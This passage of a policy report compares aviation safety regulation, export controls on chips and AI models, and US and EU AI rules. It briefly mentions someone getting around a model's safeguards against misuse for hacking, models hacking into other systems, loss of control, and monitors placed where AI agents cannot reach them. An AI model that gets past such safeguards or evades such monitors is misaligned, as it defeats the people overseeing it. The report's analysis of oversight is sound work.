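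Commercial interests lay behind the principles on both sides. Zaidi's *Wings for Peace* (2021) explains that a strong international authority would have protected British airlines from American competition, while most American internationalists, like their government and industry, wanted as little regulation as possible. *No Global Control* (1944), a report in New Zealand's *Grey River Argus*, describes how the Americans insisted on a body with only consultative and technical functions.

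The Americans mostly got their way. The treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), gives every state "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". Airlines need a country's permission to run scheduled flights into it, and governments still mostly negotiate routes in pairs. The treaty also exempts military aircraft, including the bombers that had prompted the discussion. Its lasting contribution was in safety, where governments disagreed much less.

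### How the standards work

The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 members. Microsoft's chapter on ICAO and the treaty text describe a system with five steps:

1. ICAO's members or its 36-state Council pick a safety problem, and technical experts draft a standard.
2. The Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. It takes effect unless a majority of all members object.
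3. Each state writes the standard into its own law. A state that departs from it must notify ICAO, which tells the other members.
4. National authorities certify aircraft and airlines and license pilots.
5. Other states accept those certificates, provided that the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

The fifth step, mutual recognition, gives states a reason to carry out the others. Without it, an airline that flies to fifty countries might have to satisfy fifty separate inspectorates. The voting rule also prevents any single government from blocking an aviation standard, whereas one government can hold up the biological weapons talks.

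ICAO has very little power to punish. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. If an airline defies a final ruling in a dispute between states, members must close their airspace to it, and a state in default can lose its vote. But such rulings are extremely rare. ICAO's Council first decided the merits of a dispute between governments in May 2025, when it held Russia responsible for shooting down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014.

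### Audits and the American market

ICAO audits its members' national regulators, not their airlines. Its auditors check whether each regulator has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working surveillance system. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the worldwide average score had reached 69% in 2025. Regulators did worst at resolving safety problems they had already identified, keeping enough technical staff and carrying out continuing inspections.

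A poor audit has little effect on a country unless someone acts on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has itself assessed foreign regulators since 1992. It puts countries that meet ICAO standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2.

The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight codes. The FAA offered technical help and restored the higher rating in September 2023. Until then, Mexican airlines had a strong commercial reason to want a better regulator. The European Union uses a stricter measure, a blacklist of airlines that may not fly there.

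This arrangement gives countries a reason to meet ICAO's standards, much as the trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention gave them a reason to join. But a country whose airlines have no prospect of flying to America or Europe loses little by failing to meet the standards. Nor can anyone easily put the United States in Category 2, which became important when the FAA itself made a serious mistake.

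### Investigation without blame

The Chicago Convention requires the country where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry, and the country that registered the aircraft can send observers. Under ICAO's later standards, the inquiry's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still punish people and award damages, but in separate proceedings, because a mechanic who expects the investigators to prosecute him has good reason to withhold information.

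Confidential reporting applies the same logic to near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

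The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crash or a crime. NASA has since received more than two million reports, and the scheme has become a model for proposals to share reports of AI incidents.

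The reports reveal hazards but not how common they are, because people choose what to report. Accident investigations suffer from delays. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says the airline association IATA worries that late investigations are holding back safety improvements.

### How much safer, and why

From 1968 to 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, which made flying about 39 times safer, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported by MIT News.

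ICAO recorded four fatal accidents on 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 in 2024. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because a single crash, of an Air India Boeing 787 in June, killed 260 people. IATA counted eight fatal accidents that year, while Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) counts three, partly because it leaves out the Air India crash until investigators establish the cause. With numbers this small, longer periods are more informative. By IATA's count, the rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

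Regulators deserve only part of the credit for this. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines would have wanted them anyway because they are faster and cheaper to maintain. Insurers charge airlines with bad safety records more, and an airline can quickly lose customers after a crash. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits software that stops pilots from exceeding safe flying limits with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91% compared with the previous generation of jets. Airbus sells the newer jets, and better airlines may be more likely to fly them, so the software alone probably accounts for a smaller reduction.

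Regulation most clearly deserves credit where a safety device exists but an airline gains little by being the only one to buy it. A collision-avoidance system, for example, depends on other aircraft carrying equipment it can detect, and ICAO's standards made that equipment common. Credit for ground-proximity warnings is shared. Don Bateman, an engineer at a private company, invented the device, and some airlines bought it voluntarily. The FAA required it on large American airliners after the 1974 crash near Dulles.

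Differences between countries also suggest that oversight improves safety. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three tiers, and passengers in the bottom tier were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the top tier. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so better aircraft cannot explain the whole gap. But they sorted countries partly by safety record, which guarantees some gap, and poorer countries also have older fleets and worse airports. Good oversight probably accounts for a substantial part of the difference, but nobody has isolated its effect.

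### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking for it. American regulators have delegated such work for decades because manufacturers have more engineers and know their own designs best. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all of this work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year.

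With MCAS, delegation went wrong in several ways:

- **Design.** The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.
- **Information.** Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers reviewing the aircraft did not know. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.
- **Testing.** Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with what he judged would be catastrophic results. Congressional investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.
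- **Commercial pressure.** Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new.

After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle the malfunction. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

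After the second crash, the regulator that had certified the MAX was among the last to ground it.

| Date in March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounded the MAX, followed by Indonesia. The FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union, among others, suspended flights. |
| 13 March | Canada and then the United States grounded it. |

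The case shows both the danger of mutual recognition and a protection against it. Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's judgement, so its mistake led airlines around the world to fly aircraft with the same flaw. But those countries had kept the right to close their own airspace, and they used it within days, without waiting for the United States or an ICAO vote. A single world regulator with sole authority over certification might have defended its decision for longer.

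American airlines could not fly the MAX again until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator. European regulators did their own review and cleared the plane in January 2021. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and forbids managers to pressure those employees.

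Boeing's manufacturing problems continued after these reforms. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had failed to reinstall four bolts. Nobody died, and this time the FAA grounded the affected model within a day. It also limited Boeing's production. In September 2025, however, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for new aircraft, in alternate weeks. The FAA returned to delegation despite the 346 deaths in the earlier MAX crashes because it still lacked the staff to do without it.

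### Conditions that helped

Aviation has been unusually easy to regulate. Crashes are public, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders, so regulators cannot easily deny that something went wrong. Airlines want common rules because they earn money from international flights. Airbus and Boeing build most large airliners, so correcting one design can make thousands of aircraft safer.

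Slow product cycles also help, because an aircraft type stays in service for decades, which gives its faults time to appear. But they contributed to the 737 MAX's problems too. The 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing kept extending the design partly because a new one would have needed full certification and more pilot training.

ICAO's record on climate change suggests how much the shared interest in safety matters. With the same members, it has struggled to limit airlines' carbon emissions, which are about 2.5% of the world total. The European Union lost patience and tried to charge foreign airlines under its own scheme. ICAO's compromise relies on offsetting emissions. It was voluntary through 2026, and China and Russia declined to join during that phase. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, treats aviation as one possible model for AI, but notes that aviation's rules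 focus narrowly on safety and that enforcement varies between countries.

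## Export controls: suppliers agreeing on what not to sell

Export controls are for cases where a buyer wants something that suppliers would rather it didn't have, unlike aviation rules, which work largely because governments and airlines everywhere want safe flights. The few countries that make a sensitive product agree on a list of goods, and each requires its companies to get a licence before selling them abroad. Officials look at the product, the buyer, the stated use and the risk of resale, then approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it.

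Suppliers can act quickly because the buyer's government doesn't have to agree to anything. But a country that hasn't agreed to the controls has no duty to admit inspectors or punish its own smugglers. Export controls therefore tend to slow the spread of a technology without stopping it, and they work only until someone outside the supplier group can make the product.

### Three suppliers' clubs

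| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1949–1994 | Since 1975 | Since 1996 |
| Members | 17 at the end | 48 | 42 |
| Aimed at | The Soviet bloc and China | Any country that might build a bomb | No named country |
| Goods | Arms, nuclear items, industrial technology | Nuclear and related dual-use items | Conventional arms and dual-use items |
| Who decides on a sale | Any member could veto an exception | Each government, under shared conditions | Each government |

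The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, at the start of the Cold War. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the consent of all the others.

This veto could not stop a company that lied about what it was selling. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled machines for milling ships' propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. Officials approved licence papers that described much simpler machines. CoCom learned the truth only in December 1985, when a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to it. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter, and American officials were furious, although Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Congress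 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years, and Japan tightened its licensing.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which had used foreign equipment supplied for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union was a founding member because, like the United States, it didn't want more countries to get nuclear weapons. Under American pressure, France dropped plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Pakistan turned to centrifuges instead and bought many of the parts from European companies, since export control lists didn't yet cover them. The group added a list of dual-use goods in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had built much of its secret nuclear programme with ordinary industrial imports. It also began requiring buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear material.

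In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to exempt India from that requirement. Even so, the group's controls have a firmer basis than those of the other supplier groups because most buyers have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so refusing a sale helps enforce a promise the buyer has already made.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom after the Cold War and admitted Russia. Members keep common lists and tell each other about sales they have refused. Any member may still make a sale that another has refused, whereas in CoCom a single objection stopped a sale. Changing the lists takes consensus, so one member can block a new control. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates on its own, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the members have struggled to add new technologies. Western members have worked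 around this by adopting matching national rules. In September 2024, for example, the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls.

### Encryption: a product nobody could hold back

American law once classed strong encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s the only versions companies could easily export were those with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possibilities.

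In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile his supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which could legally leave the country, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies were losing sales to them, and online shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business. The government lifted most of its export limits on encryption in January 2000.

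The controls kept the encryption in much of the world's software weak through the 1990s. Programmers left support for the weak keys in place, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Why AI chips looked easier

Unlike software, chips can't be copied by downloading them, and few companies can make advanced ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

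On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 scored 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. But the limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the A100's rate to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

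In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate condition, which brought the A800 and the faster H800 under the controls (Simpson Thacher, 2023). Engineers can work out from any published threshold what they may still build, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only 2,368 but had the fast memory that greatly helps in running trained models.

Controls on memory are harder to design around because every advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory. This memory makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024.

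The Americans also needed the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate, because Chinese factories could have bought Dutch and Japanese tools instead of American ones. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on some of ASML's older but still advanced machines followed in September. The governments acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have objected. Chinese factories bought heavily before the deadlines, and American toolmakers complained for years that foreign rivals faced looser rules.

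### Four years of changes

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China |
| October 2023 | Catches chips designed around the first rule |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration requires licences for chips worldwide and controls some AI models |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales to China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the worldwide licensing rule |
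| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | It agrees to consider sales of the much faster H200 |
| November 2026 | It restricts chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The H200 scores 15,832, more than three times the 2022 limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions for applicants. They may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the policy could allow up to a million chips into China, or about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year.

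Officials could defend the change by saying that American companies had moved on to better chips, so China would still be behind. But raising the limit as chips improve only preserves a lead, which is a different aim from the 2022 policy of denying China a particular capability with a fixed limit. Sales also depended on China, whose authorities restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed the chips to be sold there again.

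### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Its researchers estimated the trade in two ways. On the export side, they started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations alleged had been diverted, then scaled that figure up to account for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each might sell. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. These are reassuringly close, although both estimates use some of the same cases.

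The estimate's weak point is the assumed share of smuggling that comes to light. The alleged total would imply about 375,000 H100-equivalents if that share were 80% and about 3 million if it were 10%, before any discount for false allegations or failed deliveries. The researchers chose a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

Trade records offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches are common, and the category includes ordinary servers. However, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server in this trade, a price that only AI servers reach. They think restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up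 in China.

American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In October 2026 they arrested the owner of a Californian business over servers worth more than $300 million, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing that chips report their own location. The paper notes that investigators in such cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Nobody routinely checks where a chip is after it is sold, and dealers in China break no Chinese law by reselling it.

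Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, and mostly did so legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of it from domestic companies and rented capacity overseas. Some Chinese firms had their foreign subsidiaries buy the chips. In May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance that such sales needed a licence, wherever the subsidiary was. It said the requirement had been in force all along, but its 2025 promise not to enforce the worldwide rule had left room for doubt.

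The November 2026 rule is meant to close these routes. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. American companies that run data centres in the five countries are exempt, which gives them an advantage over local competitors.

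The Treasury Secretary said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Commerce both promotes and restricts American exports, the same kind of double role that critics disliked at the National Institutes of Health in the 1970s.

### The effect on Chinese AI

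China is short of computing power. Epoch AI's trackers show that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The controls cannot explain the whole gap, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres. But Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so China lost its main supplier.

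Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and used them very efficiently. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. A chip shortage probably limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve more than it limits the company's ability to train one good model. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although weaker demand and lower prices may explain some of the gap.

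### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. No item on an export list crosses a border, and the stronger model's developer may mistake the distiller for ordinary customers.

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an American model and of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Gear Live notes that no court has tested the allegation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations against Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

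The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it has helped Chinese developers, and no public evidence separates its effect from that of clever engineering or smuggled chips. American companies and officials have an interest in stressing it, since it makes Chinese progress look copied.

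If distillation accounts for much of that progress, controls on chips alone will achieve less than their supporters hope. Companies can ban suspicious accounts and limit what their models output, but text is nearly as easy to copy as PGP was. Still, a developer who relies on distillation has to wait for someone else to build a better model.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to finished AI models. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

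The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood someone had found a way around the model's protections against misuse for hacking. It argued that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official said the company's reaction to the government's concerns had damaged trust.

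The U.S. government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the company had to delay the model's full release, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The episode showed that export law can take a model off the market within hours, faster than any other tool the government had used on AI. It is also a crude tool, since a rule about foreigners ended up taking the model away from Americans too. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds an aircraft, it normally names the fault and what would fix it, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Outsiders still can't judge whether the order prevented any harm. Foreign customers learned that the US government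 could cut them off without warning.

### Time, leverage and their price

Export controls have given the United States more time, probably months in the quality of models and longer in the number of chips. That time is valuable only if someone uses it, for instance to secure data centres or improve safety testing, and the controls don't require anyone to do so.

They have also given it leverage. In 2024 G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment so that it could work with Microsoft and keep its access to American chips. Belfield would make this a general bargain in which countries could import advanced chips only if they accepted international oversight of AI.

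The controls have also cost companies business. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter when the government halted H20 sales. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites a count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule. The controls also gave Huawei a home market with less competition. Nvidia long argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but China began subsidising its chip industry years before 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that looser sales rules did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. Selling more would earn American companies money, but it probably wouldn't make China stop trying to replace them.

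China also uses export controls. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. That November, China and the United States each suspended some of their controls for a year.

Of the chip controls' drawbacks, the damage to trust is the hardest to measure. Chinese officials regard the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and President Trump's government announced the latest rule as he set off to meet President Xi. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries reactors if they accepted inspection. By contrast, the United States has never told China what it could do on AI safety to get the chip controls lifted, so the controls give Beijing no reason to change how it develops AI.

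## Rules for AI in the United States and the European Union

When the US government took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it used export law because it had no law on the safety of AI models. The European Union has had such a law since 2024. Both governments are trying to supervise the same few companies, most of them American. The EU relies on binding rules and a regulator, while the United States relies mainly on promises that company leaders have made to the president.

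### What the AI Act requires

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. One chapter covers general-purpose models. Since August 2025, companies that release new ones have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so a developer with 10,000 of them would cross the line in about a month:

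10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Training a model at the threshold costs roughly $14 million at $2 per chip per hour. The threshold excludes universities and most start-ups but covers all the leading developers. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it, and can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also apply the same rules to smaller models.

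Developers of these models have four extra duties:

1. Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
3. Report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model, and they must usually bring in outside evaluators. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

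Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a simple way to show that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

### A small regulator with large powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

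The AI Office does this work with a small staff, which the Commission put at more than 125 people in 2025, about a quarter of the number at the chemical weapons inspectorate. Many of them work on things other than supervision, because the office also funds AI research and encourages European businesses to use AI. The nuclear agency and the National Institutes of Health have also combined promotion with oversight. The office began with about €46.5 million, mostly moved from other EU programmes, and the Commission has since offered contractors about €9 million to help with technical testing.

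National governments enforce much of the rest of the Act and are still writing their own rules for it. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists an Italian decree on liability among the developments of September 2026.

### The White House accord

According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the Trump administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, and Vice President Vance praised this preference on 29 September 2026. That day, the president and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

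The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls** track what a model can do and how it behaves, in training as well as after release. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
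3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** checks them again.
4. **A committee of independent directors** on the company's board receives everyone's reports.

The accord set no penalties or timetable, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Both had signed the European code, while Meta, which had refused the code, signed the accord. The companies may have had several reasons, but Meta at least was willing to make similar promises when no regulator could enforce them.

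Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text allows that laws might eventually follow.

Earlier pledges that companies made to President Biden's White House in 2023 and 2024 give some reason for doubt. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them, and the average score was just over half of the maximum. The companies may have done more than they published, but the pledges are of little use to outsiders who can't check whether they were kept.

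### What has happened since

Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But within days he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four officials, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. It has no legal powers and no budget. Trump said its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), so this overseer, too, is meant to promote AI.

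The task force adopted a charter on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber, biological and control risks, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force's 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027. On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agencies advised developers to limit agents' access to networks and to put monitoring systems where agents can't reach them, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

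The accord got its first deadlines only in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies will hire outside auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This schedule is faster than most legislation and partly answers the complaint about the missing timetable, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Avani Desai, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), saw a giant loophole in the provision for independent assessments and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments, so stricter requirements would bring it business, but the question is a good one.

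According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write the standards. He knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission. American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves, but the law requires them to join the self-regulatory body, and the Commission can overrule it. The accord doesn't require companies to join such a body or give the government power to overrule one.

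### Congress and the states

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have required government review of frontier models. He used a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz blocked it, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Several other proposals circulated that year.

| 2026 proposal | What it would do | State in early December |
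|---|---|---|
| House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Set federal rules and suspend state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Make AI firms legally responsible for taking care, let Washington block unsafe models, override state laws | Talks stalled before the election |
| Warner's bill | Make reviews of frontier models mandatory | Blocked on 29 September |
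| Anthropic's draft | Register outside evaluators and let courts block a model in extreme cases | Under revision after criticism |

ArcaMax describes the 269-page House draft. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) gives the terms of the Senate draft, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports the breakdown of the talks. Both drafts would create federal rules in exchange for limiting state ones, which is one reason they are hard to pass. Supporters of state laws fear giving up existing rules for federal ones that turn out to be weak.

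Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but states may still move faster than Congress on AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have already moved ahead of Congress by passing transparency laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In September, California also set up schemes to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

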